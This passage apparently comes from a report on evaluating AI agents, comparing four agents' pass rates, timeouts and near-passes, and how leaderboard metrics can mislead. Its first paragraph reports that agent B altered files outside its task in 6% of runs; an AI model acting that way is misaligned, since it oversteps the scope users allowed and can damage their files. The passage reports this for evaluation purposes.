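B also altered files outside the task in 6% of its runs. If B fully passed the task in some of those runs, counting them as failures would lower its main score, perhaps by half. Because of this risk, a buyer should run B on a copy of their files.

C and D have the same main number for different reasons. Almost half of D's runs ran out of time, so its developers should first give it four hours and see how the curve changes. C rarely runs out of time. It has the highest mean pass rate of the four, so a leaderboard sorted by that mean would put it first even though it almost never finishes a task.

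C has three full passes and another 90 near-passes at the 95% threshold. Suppose the check-by-check file shows that 60 of those near-passes fail only the checks on line endings. Fixing the line endings would raise C's main score from 1% to 21%, well above A's and B's. Readers could have predicted this jump from the check-by-check file, but not from the main score alone.
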